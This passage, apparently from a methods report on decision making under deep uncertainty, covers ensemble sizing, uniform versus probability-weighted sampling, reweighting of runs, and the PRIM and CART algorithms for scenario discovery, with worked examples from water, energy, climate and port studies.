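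The analyst needs repeated runs to estimate how likely failure is at each point. If the true failure probability is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with ten repeats and 5 points with 100 (own arithmetic). Labelling a point a failure after a single run therefore blurs the boundaries that rule search is meant to find. When comparing policies, the analyst can use the same random numbers for each, for the same reason as using the same scenarios.

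### How many runs a surrogate needs

A common rule of thumb for fitting a surrogate is to start with ten runs per input, or n = 10d. Loeppky and colleagues tested it for Gaussian processes, counting a surrogate as useful if its typical error was below 10% of the output's range. In the four-input yeast model, going beyond 40 runs brought only minor improvements.

Whether the rule works depends mainly on how sharply the output varies. In the Gaussian process they used, the correlation between the outputs at two points x and x′ is

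exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

so a large θⱼ means that the output changes quickly with input j. The sum of these values, τ, measures the total sensitivity. In simulations with 5 to 20 inputs, ten runs per input were enough on average when τ was at most 10, and usually not enough when it was 20 or more. Difficult functions became much easier to predict when a few inputs accounted for most of the sensitivity.

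The value of τ also determines how much extra runs help. With ten inputs, halving the average error takes about twice as many runs when τ = 3, nine times as many when τ = 20, and 140 times as many when τ = 40 (own arithmetic from the reported rates).

These simulations used functions drawn from the Gaussian process itself, which favours the surrogate. Real models can be harder to approximate. For the sea-ice model, which has 13 inputs, increasing the runs from 69 to 157 left the largest errors for two outputs at nearly half of each output's range. By contrast, an ocean model with seven inputs needed only 36 runs, because three of the inputs had almost no effect. Harari and colleagues (2018) warn that ten runs per input tend to give poor accuracy for models that are complicated or have many inputs.

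*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) used a Latin hypercube of 500 runs for 30 inputs to fit its Gaussian processes. That is about 17 runs per input, which is more than the rule requires.

### Why rule search needs more

A surrogate can use distant runs to predict a smooth output, but a rule-finding algorithm needs enough runs inside the region of interest. If a rule restricts k inputs to half of their ranges, the region contains on average one run in 2^k. For eight inputs, the table compares the 80 runs given by the sizing rule for surrogates with the number needed to put 50 runs in the region. The target of 50 is illustrative, and the numbers needed to reach it were calculated for this report.

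| Region | Share of the space | Expected runs out of 80 | Runs needed for 50 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs in half their range | 1/4 | 20 | 200 |
| Three inputs in half | 1/8 | 10 | 400 |
| Five inputs in half | 1/32 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| Eight inputs in half | 1/256 | 0.3 | 12,800 |
| Three inputs in a quarter | 1/64 | 1.3 | 3,200 |
| Three inputs in a tenth | 1/1,000 | 0.08 | 50,000 |

When few runs are of interest, an algorithm can also find spurious rules. Suppose an ensemble with eight inputs contains four failures unrelated to any input. The chance that all four fall in the same half of at least one input's range is about 66%. With ten failures, it is under 2% (own arithmetic).

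For sensitivity analysis, Moallemi and colleagues cite rules of thumb of 100 to 1,000 runs per input for methods that compare the inputs of successful and failed runs, and about 1,000 or more per input for variance-based methods. They caution that no rule holds for every application.

### Testing whether a result is stable

Moallemi and colleagues describe two tests that an analyst can use afterwards to check whether the ensemble was large enough. Convergence analysis repeats the analysis on smaller subsets of the runs to see whether the result depends on the number of runs. Robustness analysis repeats it on different sets of the same size to see whether the result depends on which points were sampled.

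In practice, the analyst can run a design, record the result, double the number of runs and compare. If the result is a rule, the analyst should check whether the same inputs appear in it, how far their limits move, and how much the share of interesting runs inside the region changes. Doubling a Latin hypercube or extending a Sobol sequence to the next power of two keeps the design balanced at both sizes, whereas a random half of a Latin hypercube is not itself a Latin hypercube. Because the larger set contains the smaller one, the two results agree more than independent results would, so comparing the original runs with the added runs is a stricter test.

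These tests should keep runs that share a scenario together. The lake region contains 510 runs, 79% of them successful. The standard error of that percentage is 1.8 points if the runs are treated as independent random draws. But they come from only 102 scenarios, so the standard error is about 4.0 points if the policies make no difference (own arithmetic). Stable results also don't show that the ranges are right. A lake ensemble with the loss rate capped at 0.36 would converge just as smoothly but miss most of the successes.

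### Choices made for the GCAM ensembles

Several research groups have built large ensembles with GCAM, and their designs differ in how they divide a limited number of runs. *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (Jonathan Lamontagne and colleagues, 2018) describes one. *Uncertainty exploration with GCAM* (Snyder, Hutchinson and colleagues) summarises a later ensemble by Dawn Woodard and others.

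| Ensemble | What varied | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamontagne and colleagues | Socioeconomic and climate policy assumptions | All combinations | 33,750 |
| Dolan and colleagues | Seven factors with two to five settings each | All combinations | 3,000 |
| Woodard and colleagues | Twelve energy inputs, each high or low | All combinations | 4,096 |
| Holmes and colleagues | Nine of those inputs made continuous, three left with two settings | Latin hypercube, with random settings for the other three | 4,096 |

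A grid multiplies in size with every added input or setting, so Dolan and colleagues saved runs by bundling assumptions. They used one factor for population and income and another for agriculture, and took the settings for both from the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which are standard storylines about the world's future. A third factor determined whether the remaining assumptions, such as fossil fuel costs, followed the first factor or the second. Bundling kept the ensemble to 3,000 runs, but analysts cannot separate the effects of assumptions that always change together.

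Mixing the storylines was worthwhile because most scenarios with extreme economic effects combined elements of different storylines. Each of the seven factors was the most influential in at least one of the 235 river basins. Running all combinations also produced 600 groups of five scenarios that differed only in the climate model, so the researchers could isolate its effect. A Latin hypercube contains no such matched groups unless the analyst crosses it with the climate models, as with policies.

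Holmes and colleagues made nine inputs continuous because a high-or-low design tests only the corners of the cube. They trained a neural network surrogate on the new runs, and its predictions matched GCAM almost perfectly on runs not used in training. Snyder and colleagues found that the best training set combined high-or-low runs with random points from the interior, and that about 800 runs were enough, rather than 4,000.

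## Uniform exploration and probability-weighted Monte Carlo

In Monte Carlo analysis, the analyst assigns a probability distribution to every input and draws the inputs for each run from those distributions. The outputs then show how likely each outcome is, given the assigned distributions. In uniform exploration, the analyst spreads the runs evenly over the input ranges and looks for the conditions that separate one kind of outcome from another.

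### Why a share of runs is not a probability

In the earlier example, runaway growth occurs only when three inputs all lie in the top tenth of their ranges, which happens in about one run in 1,000 in a uniform ensemble. If the analyst instead believes that each input follows a triangular distribution that covers the same range and peaks in the middle, each input has a 2% chance of falling in its top tenth. The probability of runaway growth is then 8 in a million, 125 times smaller (own arithmetic). Only the assumed input distributions differ between the two cases. The uniform figure measures the share of the input space where runaway growth occurs, and it equals the probability only for someone who believes that the inputs are uniform and independent.

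Runaway growth requires three high inputs, whatever the input distributions. But an analyst is unlikely to discover this rule by Monte Carlo, because with the triangular distributions it would take 125,000 runs on average to produce a single case.

Doss-Gollin assigns Monte Carlo to parametric uncertainty, where analysts know the equations but not the exact parameter values. Analysts can also assign probabilities to rival versions of an equation, but those probabilities are usually harder to defend than a distribution for a measured quantity.

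### The distribution and the sampler are separate choices

Writers sometimes contrast "Latin hypercube sampling" with "Monte Carlo" as if the first meant uniform exploration. In fact, any sampler can serve either purpose, because the distribution enters only when the analyst converts each coordinate u to a model input with

x = F⁻¹(u),

where F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that the input is at most x. If F is uniform, the design explores the range evenly. With any other F, the same points produce a probability-weighted sample.

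Helton and Davis describe how the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant used Latin hypercubes in this way. The distributions expressed degrees of belief about the correct values. The diameter of waste particles was uniform on a logarithmic scale from 0.04 mm to 20 cm, and the logarithm of one rock layer's permeability followed a Student's t distribution. A switch for microbial decay had three settings, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

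A single study can also combine the two approaches. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) examined whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect its container terminals against flooding at their next upgrade. They used past observations to fit a joint probability distribution for the steady part of sea-level rise. They treated five other inputs as deeply uncertain and covered their ranges with a 500-point Latin hypercube. Those inputs included the rate of any abrupt rise from melting ice (0 to 30 mm a year), the year it might begin, and the lifetime of a terminal (30 to 100 years).

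### The case against a single distribution

Robust-decision analysts object that using a single distribution often implies more knowledge than anyone has. For a high-emissions future, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100, where "likely" left roughly a one-third chance that the true value would fall outside that range. Many distributions fit this statement but give widely different probabilities for a rise of, say, two metres, which matters far more to a port than the middle of the range. Sriver and colleagues warn that a decision based on one distribution may be very sensitive to its least reliable parts.

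Asking experts may not solve the problem. Expert judgement works best when analysts can check it against known data, which they cannot do for unobserved events. Experts also tend to be overconfident. Sriver and colleagues cite historical estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron as examples. In recent decades, assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged as models improved, an effect known as negative learning.

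A further, practical objection is that a dispute over probabilities can block the analysis if the parties to a decision have to agree on them before it begins. Lempert argued in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and repeated the argument in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

Sriver and colleagues add that treating a deeply uncertain input as well understood is the more serious mistake, because it can produce a policy that fails in futures nobody examined. The opposite mistake means more runs and a more complicated analysis.

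### The case for using probabilities

Probabilists reply that people nearly always know something about which values are more likely, and that uniform exploration discards this information. It also samples extremes heavily. With eight inputs, 83% of uniform runs have at least one input in the top or bottom tenth of its range, compared with 28% for independent triangular distributions that peak in the middle (own arithmetic). If failures are concentrated in the corners of the input space, a uniform ensemble can make a sound policy look fragile.

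Readers can still supply their own probabilities when scientists decline to give any. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider criticised the IPCC for not assigning probabilities to its emissions scenarios. He argued that this caused confusion and made it easier for people to emphasise extreme outcomes, and he wanted scientists to estimate probabilities even when the estimates would be highly uncertain.

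A more fundamental objection is that analysts who claim to avoid probabilities may be using them implicitly. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether the robustness measures used in RDM depend on a hidden uniform distribution. One common measure is the share of futures in which a policy meets its goal. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, this share is the policy's expected value when all futures are equally likely. Choosing the policy with the highest share is then equivalent to applying the Laplace criterion, which treats all possibilities as equally probable. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence for their own robustness measure.

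Counting probability distributions instead of futures still assumes uniform weights, but on the distributions rather than the futures. The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966 and which partly inspired RDM, selects the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments. Suppose option A beats option B by 3 units in one state of the world and loses by 1 unit in the other. A has the higher expected value whenever the first state has a probability above ¼, which covers three quarters of the possible probabilities (own arithmetic). The three-quarters figure gives equal weight to every probability between 0 and 1.

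The objection is strong against conclusions based on counting runs, such as "policy A is more robust because it succeeds in 80% of futures". It is weaker against statements of conditions, such as "policy A fails when demand grows quickly and costs stay high", because people can accept such a statement while disagreeing about how likely the conditions are.

### Uniform on which scale?

Sampling an input evenly is not a neutral way to express ignorance, as the earlier example of a growth rate and its reciprocal showed. A forecasting model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how large the effect can be. The model appears in the research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of its inputs, v, describes how quickly AI takes over research tasks as it becomes more capable. To raise the automated share of tasks from 50% to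 73%, AI software must become e^(1/v) times more efficient. The note puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required efficiency gain is between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

How often v exceeds 0.45, which corresponds to a gain of less than about ninefold, depends on which quantity the design spreads evenly (own arithmetic).

| Quantity sampled evenly | Share of runs with v above 0.45 |
|---|---|
| v | 51% |
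| The logarithm of v | 38% |
| 1/v | 27% |
| The efficiency gain, e^(1/v) | 8% |

All four designs cover the same values of v, and an analyst could call any of them uniform. The limits of the range also affect the share. According to the note, one reader, David Rein, would start the range of 1/v at 2.1. Sampling 1/v evenly from 2.1 to 4.2 reduces the share from 27% to 6%. METR uses triangular distributions, but the change of scale affects these too, since v no longer has a triangular distribution after the conversion, according to the note.

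A box drawn on one scale remains a box on another, because a rule such as "v is above 0.45" is the same as "1/v is below 2.22". However, changing the sampling scale changes the proportion of runs inside the box, as well as its coverage and density, the measures that analysts use to choose between boxes. A search algorithm may therefore settle on different limits.

### Whether exploration can be neutral

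Water planners often describe uniform exploration as scenario-neutral, because it treats the uncertain factors as independent and no combination as more likely than another. Julianne Quinn, Antonia Hadjimichael, Patrick Reed and Scott Steinschneider tested this claim in a 2020 drought study of the Upper Colorado River Basin. The factors most worth monitoring differed between the study's four designs, so a planner who relied on a single design might have monitored the wrong indicators. Reed (2020) explains in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that the designs represented three rival views of future water scarcity and led to different conclusions about how robust the system was.

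The input ranges chosen for a design can change the ranking of factors. Suppose a shortage is the sum of two independent inputs with equal ranges, each of which explains half of the variance. If the analyst doubles the range of the first input, its variance quadruples and it explains 80% of the total, although the model has not changed. Ignoring correlation can also distort the results. If the shortage is the difference between two inputs with equal variances, a correlation of 0.8 removes 80% of its variance (own arithmetic), so a design that assumes independence would greatly overstate how much the shortage varies. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, a conference abstract on the same river basin, warns that assuming uniform and independent inputs could bias both which factors appear most important and which policies appear most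 robust.

Reed concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore a complex problem, and that analysts should explore different experimental designs as well as different inputs. Eos reports similar advice from the paper, that planners should consider several competing hypotheses because nobody can know which scenarios are most plausible. In practice, this means repeating the study with different ranges, scales and correlations, and checking which findings persist. This requires more runs, and the analyst still has to choose which designs to compare. Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed continued this work in a 2021 talk, *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*.

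The result weakens the claim that uniform exploration avoids assumptions, and it is a reason to keep assumptions about ranges and correlations visible and easy to change. It isn't a reason to prefer Monte Carlo, since a probability distribution also fixes both.

### Exploring first and weighting later

Analysts can postpone the choice of probabilities. They run the model over a uniform design, look for the conditions behind each outcome, and only then give each run a weight that reflects someone's beliefs. If p(x) is the probability density that a person assigns to an input point and u(x) is the density from which the design sampled it, the weight of run i is

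wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ).

With yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of failure is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

People who disagree about the probabilities can each apply their own weights to the same ensemble without rerunning the model. The probability distribution p can include correlations between inputs.

The table applies this method to the five-run Latin hypercube constructed earlier, assuming that both inputs have triangular distributions that peak in the middle of their ranges. On the unit scale, each triangular density is 4u below ½ and 4(1 − u) above it. The uniform density is 1, so each run's weight is the product of the two triangular densities (own arithmetic).

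| Run | u₁ | u₂ | Density, input 1 | Density, input 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

If runs 1 and 4 are failures, they make up 40% of the runs but 50% of the total weight.

Iman and Conover developed a version of this method for Latin hypercubes, which Helton and Davis describe. The slices divide the input space into n^d cells, where n is the number of runs and d the number of inputs. Each run's weight is the probability of its cell under the new distributions, multiplied by n^(d−1). If all cells are equally probable, every run gets a weight of 1/n, as in an ordinary average. With these weights, the estimated mean is correct on average over many random designs.

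Weighting also removes the dependence on scale, although the choice of scale still affects precision. Suppose the analyst explores 1/v evenly, but a colleague believes that v itself is uniform over the same range. The correct weights are then proportional to v², and with enough runs the weighted estimate approaches the colleague's 51% probability that v exceeds 0.45 (own derivation).

### What weighting costs

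Unequal weights reduce precision because a few runs count heavily and many hardly count at all. The effective sample size estimates how many runs drawn directly from the new distribution would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

n_eff equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. For the five runs in the table, it is 4.0.

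For a large ensemble, the fraction of the sample size that survives weighting can be calculated beforehand. On the unit scale, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is the integral of p². For a triangular distribution over the full range, this integral is 4/3 wherever the peak lies, so the surviving fraction is its reciprocal, 3/4. If beliefs about the inputs are independent, the fractions multiply, giving (3/4)^d for d inputs. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 uniform runs when the triangles cover the full range of each input and when they cover only half (own arithmetic).

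| Inputs with triangular beliefs | Effective runs, full range | Effective runs, half the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 375 |
| 3 | 422 | 53 |
| 5 | 237 | 7 |
| 8 | 100 | Fewer than 1 |

With 100 effective runs, an estimated failure probability of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 runs (own arithmetic). That may be enough to compare policies with very different failure rates. Where beliefs are much narrower than the sampled ranges, the analyst needs a much larger ensemble, a new sample drawn from the beliefs, or a surrogate model to estimate the results of additional runs. Inputs that keep their uniform distribution do not reduce the effective number of runs.

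The effective sample size is a rule of thumb. It assumes independent random points, so Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences can do better on smooth outputs, and it does not depend on where the failures lie. For a rare outcome in a corner of the input space, the weighted uniform ensemble may be the better choice. In the runaway growth example, with eight inputs and triangular beliefs that peak in the middle, 50,000 uniform runs produce about 50 cases. After weighting, these are about as informative as five cases from a Monte Carlo sample, but 50,000 Monte Carlo runs would produce only 0.4 cases on average (own arithmetic).

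Weights can't fill gaps in the original design. Helton and Davis restrict the method to changes that keep the input ranges the same, because values outside the sampled range have no runs to weight. Converting a triangular sample into a uniform one requires weights of u/p, which grow without limit near the ends of the range, where p falls to zero. These weights have infinite variance, so a few runs can dominate the result (own derivation). It is therefore safer to sample broadly and then narrow the focus with weights than to start with a narrow sample.

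### Working with a range of probabilities

Sometimes even one person cannot settle on a single distribution. Imprecise probability represents that person's beliefs as a set of distributions, which gives each outcome a lower and an upper probability. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Lempert and colleagues allowed for this in 2003, when they proposed judging a policy by its expected performance across many plausible distributions.

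The lake problem shows how wide the resulting range can be. Most of its successful runs had a phosphorus loss rate above 0.36 and a sediment input above 3.49. If beliefs about the two inputs are independent, the probability of this region is the probability that the first input exceeds its threshold multiplied by the probability that the second does, so calculating it requires no weights or further runs (own arithmetic).

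| Beliefs about the two inputs | Probability of the region |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% |
| Triangular, peaking in the middle | 4% |
| Triangular, peaking at the model's default values | 6% |
| Triangular, with peaks anywhere in the ranges | 1% to 29% |

An interval from 1% to 29% may look useless, but whether it is depends on the decision.

### How probable failure must be to change the decision

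Instead of asking for the probability of failure, the analyst can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a different choice. Suppose a precaution costs C and saves B if the failure conditions occur. It is worth buying, on average, if the probability of those conditions exceeds

p* = C / B.

The parties then need to agree only on whether the true probability is above or below p*.

Sriver and colleagues built their port study around this comparison. Strengthening a terminal at its next upgrade would cost an extra 1% of the price of the upgrade. If the port did not strengthen it and floods became too frequent after τ years, the port would have to replace a terminal designed to last L years. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the cost of that early replacement, as a share of the price of an upgrade, is

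B = e^(−0.05τ) · (L − τ)/L.

For a terminal with a 60-year life, frequent flooding that starts after 30 years gives B = 11.2%, so strengthening pays if the probability of such flooding is above about 9%. If the flooding starts after 45 years, the threshold rises to 38%. Beyond about 52 years, strengthening would not pay even if the flooding were certain, because the port would lose only the terminal's last few years (own arithmetic).

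With a threshold of 9%, experts whose estimates range from 1% to 5% can agree not to strengthen the terminal, and experts whose estimates range from 12% to 30% can agree to strengthen it. If the estimates range from 3% to 20%, the disagreement affects the decision, so further research on that probability could be worthwhile.

Robalino and Lempert's climate study used a similar approach with two probabilities, one for high climate damage and one for strong coordination failures in the economy. The combination of tax and subsidy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large, so people could see which policy their own expectations supported.

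A threshold must still be compared with some probability, and its value depends on the estimates of C and B. Sriver and colleagues also carried out a fully probabilistic analysis of the port, although they used a range of terminal lifetimes rather than a distribution. For the idealised sea-level projections they tested, both methods led to similar investment recommendations. In that case, the choice of method mainly affected when the parties had to discuss probabilities. The probabilistic analysis required a joint distribution at the start, while the robust-decision analysis first identified the conditions in which strengthening pays and then assessed whether those conditions were likely enough.

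## Finding the conditions behind outcomes with PRIM and CART

After running an ensemble, the analyst looks for simple conditions on the inputs that separate the runs of interest from the rest, a step called scenario discovery. The result is usually a box, a rule such as "demand grows faster than 3% a year and fuel costs less than $50", in which each condition limits one input. Most studies find their boxes with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The main alternative is classification and regression trees (CART), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

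*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) used PRIM to find where extra greenery in Copenhagen would fail to reduce stress. Greenery generally lowered stress in the model, but high building density, crowding and personality traits such as extraversion could weaken the effect. The model was based on an outdoor experiment in Lisbon, so searching its runs cannot show whether people in Copenhagen respond the same way.

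### Labelling the runs

Before the search, the analyst labels each run 1 if it is of interest and 0 otherwise, usually by setting a cut-off on one output. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a software guide for energy studies, offers the top quarter of runs, the bottom quarter, everything above the median, everything below zero, or a custom limit such as a cost 20% above the baseline.

The cut-off can change which inputs appear in the rule. Suppose the cost of a policy equals u₁, plus 1 if a supply shock occurs (u₂ > 0.9). If the analyst labels the most expensive tenth of runs, the rule is u₂ > 0.9 and u₁ is irrelevant. The best simple rule for the most expensive half is u₁ > 0.56, which captures 89% of the labelled runs and no unlabelled runs (own arithmetic). Repeating the search with several cut-offs shows whether the same inputs keep appearing.

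A percentile cut-off also labels a fixed share of runs as expensive even when the policy is affordable in all of them. A fixed limit avoids this, but the parties have to agree on it. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change using multidimensional scenario discovery* describes this need for agreement as a barrier when decision makers weigh several goals differently. Its method works with several outputs at once, so nobody has to choose a single threshold. Other analysts cluster runs with similar outputs and look for the conditions behind each cluster.

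In *Reading Between the Boxes*, Sher (2024) applied scenario discovery to a simulation of how households and firms in a coastal economy adapt to climate change. For models with chance events, Sher warns against the usual practice of averaging repeated runs before labelling them. If a town's population collapses in half the repeats and grows in the other half, the average may show a stable population, which none of the repeats produced.

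### How PRIM works

PRIM starts with a box that covers the whole input space and shrinks it in small steps:

1. For each input, consider removing the 5% of runs in the current box with the lowest values, or the 5% with the highest.
2. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of interesting runs in the box.
3. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, such as 5% of all runs.
4. Try to expand the box by pasting thin slices back onto its faces, as long as the share of interesting runs does not fall.
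5. Choose one box from the series that these steps produced.
6. Set aside the runs in that box and search the remaining runs for another.

The choice in step 5 depends mainly on two measures:

coverage = interesting runs in the box / all interesting runs

density = interesting runs in the box / all runs in the box.

For example, an ensemble might have 200 runs and eight inputs, with 40 runs of interest. The starting box has 100% coverage and 20% density. PRIM compares 16 slices of ten runs each. If one contains no runs of interest, removing it raises the density to 40/190, or 21%. Each later slice is 5% of the remaining runs, so 27 peels leave about a quarter of the original runs (0.95²⁷), or about 50. If 30 of those 50 are of interest, coverage is 30/40, or 75%, and density is 30/50, or 60% (own arithmetic).

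Further peeling usually raises density but lowers coverage, so the analyst plots the two measures for the whole series of boxes and picks one from the curve. A planner might accept lower density to be warned of most failures, or lower coverage to get a more reliable sign of failure. Density, like any share of runs, is not generally a probability.

The third criterion is interpretability, which has no agreed measure. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) explains that analysts usually count the restricted inputs or the boxes instead. It also cites the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

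Many studies skip the pasting step. In tests on 33 models with 400 runs each, *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) found an average final density of 81.1% without pasting and 80.9% with it.

### How CART works

CART splits the whole input space into two parts at a value of one input, then splits each part again, and continues until the parts are too small or too uniform to divide. At each step it chooses the input and value that most reduce impurity. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of interesting runs is

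G = 2p(1 − p).

The impurity is 0 when all runs in a group have the same label and at most ½, when the group is evenly mixed. In the 200-run example, it starts at 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Suppose a split puts 50 runs, 30 of them interesting, in one group and the remaining 150, 10 of them interesting, in the other. The two groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.124, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.213 (own arithmetic). CART compares this average with those of all other possible splits.

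A tree grown this way can become so detailed that it fits chance patterns in the sample. Pruning merges branches that do little to reduce the tree's error. One common rule minimises that error plus a penalty for each leaf, or final group.

Each leaf is a box defined by the combined limits on the path from the top of the tree. For example, a path with the limits "cost above 40", "growth below 2%" and "cost above 55" gives the box "cost above 55 and growth below 2%". The leaves cover the entire input space without overlapping, and the analyst reports those with a high share of interesting runs.

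PRIM is "patient" because each peel removes so little that later peels can partly make up for a poor early one. Reducing a box to a twentieth of the runs takes about 58 peels of 5%, while a tree that halves the data at every split gets there in four or five splits (own arithmetic). CART also has a different objective, since a leaf with no interesting runs counts as just as pure as one with only interesting runs.

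### The renewable energy case of Bryant and Lempert

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the standard procedure for scenario discovery in a 2010 article. They analysed a proposal to produce a quarter of US electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to find the conditions that would make it expensive. Their data contain 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and the proposal is expensive in 89 of them.

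EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on the same data, with a peel of 10%. Its figures differ slightly from those in the article because its version of PRIM scores possible cuts and handles ties differently. The table shows some of the boxes PRIM found, with run counts calculated from the reported shares.

| Box | Runs | Of interest | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
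|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| PRIM, last box in the series | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |
| PRIM, chosen box | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| Chosen box with one limit removed | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |
| CART, best leaf | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% | 2 |
| CART, best two leaves together | 130 | 74 | 83% | 57% | 2 |

The last PRIM box contains only expensive runs, but it leaves out almost half of all expensive runs and restricts six inputs. The final three-input rule is much easier to explain. The policy is expensive when biomass is scarce (below 756 on a range from 450 to 998), the fallback price of biomass is high (above 150 on a range from 90 to 200), and consumers cut their demand only slightly when prices rise (an elasticity between −0.42 and −0.20, on a range that reaches −0.8).

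A second search covered the 787 runs outside this box, 21 of which were expensive. The best box it found held 48 runs, 17 of them expensive. The program rejected it because its density of 35% was well below the required 80%. The tutorial calls the 35% coverage, but only density is consistent with the run counts. Adding the box would have raised total coverage from 76% to 96% and lowered the combined density from 72% to 59% (own arithmetic).

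CART produced eight leaves. Three of them, with 618 runs in total, contained no expensive runs, which is useful for finding conditions in which the policy is safe. However, the tree never used the amount of biomass, one of PRIM's three conditions, probably because each leaf had to contain at least 5% of the runs, or 44. The best leaf had 84 runs, too few to split into two leaves of that size (own arithmetic). The tree did use the yield of cellulosic fuel, in one case to separate a leaf with a single expensive run from a leaf with none.

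### Testing whether the limits are real

PRIM nearly always finds something to cut, even in random data. If none of the eight inputs in the 200-run example had any effect, there would still be a chance of about 82% that at least one of the 16 slices in the first step contained no interesting runs (own arithmetic). PRIM would remove such a slice, and the density would rise by luck. One safeguard is to measure density on runs that the algorithm did not use to choose its cuts. *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021) describes a version of PRIM that stops at the box with the highest density on a validation set of such runs.

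Bryant and Lempert proposed two further tests. The first gives a quasi-p-value for each limit in a box. The analyst removes the limit, calculates the density of the larger box, and asks how likely the original box would be to contain at least as many interesting runs if its true density were that of the larger box. If the box has T runs and H of them are of interest, and the larger box has density q, then

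quasi-p = P(X ≥ H), where X is binomial with T trials and success probability q.

The chosen box in the renewable energy case also had a limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel. With this limit, 67 of the 87 runs in the box are expensive. Without it, 68 of 95 are expensive, or 71.6%. If each run had a 71.6% chance of being expensive, a set of 87 would contain 67 or more expensive runs about 16% of the time, so the tutorial drops the limit as not significant. The other three limits have quasi-p-values below 0.00001.

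The values are only "quasi" because PRIM chose each limit for the increase in density it produced in these same runs. A true p-value would have to account for all the other cuts PRIM could have made, so the quasi-p-value tends to overstate a limit's significance.

The second test repeats PRIM on random subsamples of the runs. In each repetition, the analyst picks the box whose coverage or density is closest to the original's and notes which inputs it restricts. The three inputs in the final rule appeared in all ten repetitions, cellulosic cost in nine, and two other inputs in two each.

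The two tests give different results for cellulosic cost. PRIM selects it reliably across subsamples, but limiting it changes the box very little. The quasi-p-value is more relevant to whether the rule needs this condition. Because the subsamples share many of the same runs, a new ensemble would be a stricter test.

### PRIM and CART on known shapes

Nobody knows the true region of interest in a real model, so researchers also test the algorithms on artificial shapes. In 2008 Lempert, Bryant and Steven Bankes compared PRIM and CART on four barrel-shaped regions with three and ten inputs. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the comparison showed that CART had the advantage of running automatically but typically made many splits, which made its results harder to interpret. Torres Lahoz and colleagues write that CART often achieves better coverage and density, but may need too many regions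 to be practical.

In their 2026 comparison, ter Horst and colleagues used 10,000 Latin hypercube points and two shapes with two inputs each: a rectangle rotated 45 degrees and a barbell (two circles joined by a bar). They blurred the shapes' edges by relabelling some nearby points as interesting. They also tested HHCART(D), a decision tree that can make slanted cuts.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
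|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They concluded that PRIM remains the best choice because neither tree gained enough accuracy to justify its more complicated rules. That conclusion depends on how much an analyst values simplicity. On the barbell, CART gained nine points of coverage and lost three of density. The harmonic mean of coverage and density, which weighs them equally, is 83% for CART and 79% for PRIM. On the rectangle, it is 77% for CART and 79% for PRIM (own arithmetic).

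The researchers chose the PRIM boxes by hand from the trade-off curve but treated the CART result as fixed, although an analyst can also choose between differently pruned trees. Two shapes with two inputs are enough to show how the methods differ, but not which works better with ten or twenty inputs.

### Slanted boundaries

Ordinary boxes fit badly when an outcome depends on a sum or difference of inputs. Suppose the region of interest is a diamond, formed by standing a square on one corner. An upright square with the same area and centre covers 83% of the diamond and has a density of 83%, however many runs the analyst makes (own arithmetic). More boxes can follow the edges more closely, but the resulting set of rules is hard to explain.

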